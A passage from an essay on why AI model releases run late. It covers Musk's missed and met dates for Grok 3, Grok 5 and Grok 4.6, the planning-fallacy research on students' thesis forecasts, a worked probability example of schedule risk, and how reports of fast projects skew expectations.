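In the summer of 2024, Musk said Grok 3 would be released by the end of the year, as TMTPOST's *AI Giants Delay Release of Next-Generation Models* (2025) recounts. *Grok 3 Launches Today* (Shein, 2025) reported the launch seven weeks after that deadline, and The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils xAI's Grok 3* also noted that the model had missed its target. Meeting the deadline was possible. Epoch AI puts Grok 3's training run at about 90 days, so a run that began in early September could have finished in early December, leaving about four weeks for post-training, testing and release, with no allowance for problems.

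The cause of the delay is unclear. TMTPOST mentions analysts who suspected xAI's small team or a more general problem with improving models by making them larger. Anthropic and Google had similar delays at the time, so a cause specific to xAI is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Grok 5 is much later. On August 7, 2025, Musk wrote that it would be out before the end of the year, and he later said the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large it Could Redefine Who* (2026). In June 2026 Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, a Swedish news report, said that the company had postponed the model several times and that nobody outside the company knew the new date. In November Musk predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. If it comes out then, it will have arrived about 17 or 18 months after his first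 announcement, instead of the less than five he originally predicted.

Musk's target date for Grok 4.6 was accurate. Qazinform's *Musk sets August target for Grok 4.6 launch* reported it in July 2026, and 9to5Mac reported the release on August 12. But Musk announced the date only weeks in advance, when most of the work was probably done. A developer can also meet a target date by giving the promised version number to a smaller model. Musk planned Grok 4.6 with 1.5 trillion parameters and called a version with 2.1 trillion Grok 4.7.

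These are only some of the dates Musk has announced, so they don't give a reliable average delay, but they fit the idea that he sometimes presents something close to a minimum build time as a forecast. He may also see the dates as goals. Ethan He told Latent Space that xAI's culture was to move fast, think from first principles and treat no goal as too ambitious. An aggressive date may make people work faster even if they miss it, but missing it will disappoint customers and investors who took it as a forecast.

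### Why plans run late

Psychologists have found the same optimism in people who aren't trying to impress investors. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called it the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 27 if everything went as well as it could. They took 55 days on average, and only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted.

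The students' ordinary predictions were much closer to their best case than to what happened. Buehler and colleagues explain that people imagine the steps of their current plan and pay little attention to how their earlier projects went. When they do remember past delays, they tend to blame events that seem unlikely to happen again. In another experiment, asking people to connect their past experience with the current task removed the bias.

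Estimating a minimum build time encourages this way of thinking, because it requires imagining every step going well. The students took about twice as long as their best-case estimate, and doubling the 82 days would give 164. A thesis is very different from a video model, so this only illustrates how large the gap between a best-case estimate and the actual time can be.

The worked estimate can be late even if every duration in it is right. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the team has to order the descriptions again, which takes another 14 days. There is also a 25 percent chance that the video run fails and adds 24 days, and a 40 percent chance that the final tests find a fault that takes 17 days to fix and retest. If these problems are unrelated and each can happen only once, the chance of avoiding all three is:

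0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 22.5 percent

The average finishing time is about 102 days. The plan has about a week to spare before a three-month deadline, and the smallest problem would delay it by two weeks. The team would therefore meet the deadline only if none of the problems happened or if it made up the time elsewhere.

These probabilities are invented, but the calculation suggests that knowing how often past large video runs failed would improve the forecast more than knowing whether captioning takes three days or four. Developers seldom publish failure rates for whole runs, so a team has to rely mostly on its own records.

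### The projects people describe

Fast projects get far more attention than ordinary ones. Latent Space promoted its interview with He as the story of a model built in three months, and it would have had less reason to invite the leader of a team that took nine. Canceled projects are even harder to find out about. A developer who learns only from published successes will therefore overestimate how common short schedules are.

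Suppose 20 teams adopted the 82-day plan, each with a 22.5 percent chance of avoiding every problem. Four or five of them would finish in less than three months. If only those teams gave interviews, all the accounts would describe fast projects. Listeners might then credit the small teams and short meetings for what was partly luck, even though the slower teams might have worked in the same way.

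One fast project shows that a schedule is possible, but forecasting also requires data on slow and cancelled projects. Publicly known delays are an incomplete record of these, because outsiders can recognise a delay only when someone has announced a date. Musk's late models are easy to find because their dates were announced, but a company that keeps its targets private can miss one by a year without outsiders noticing.
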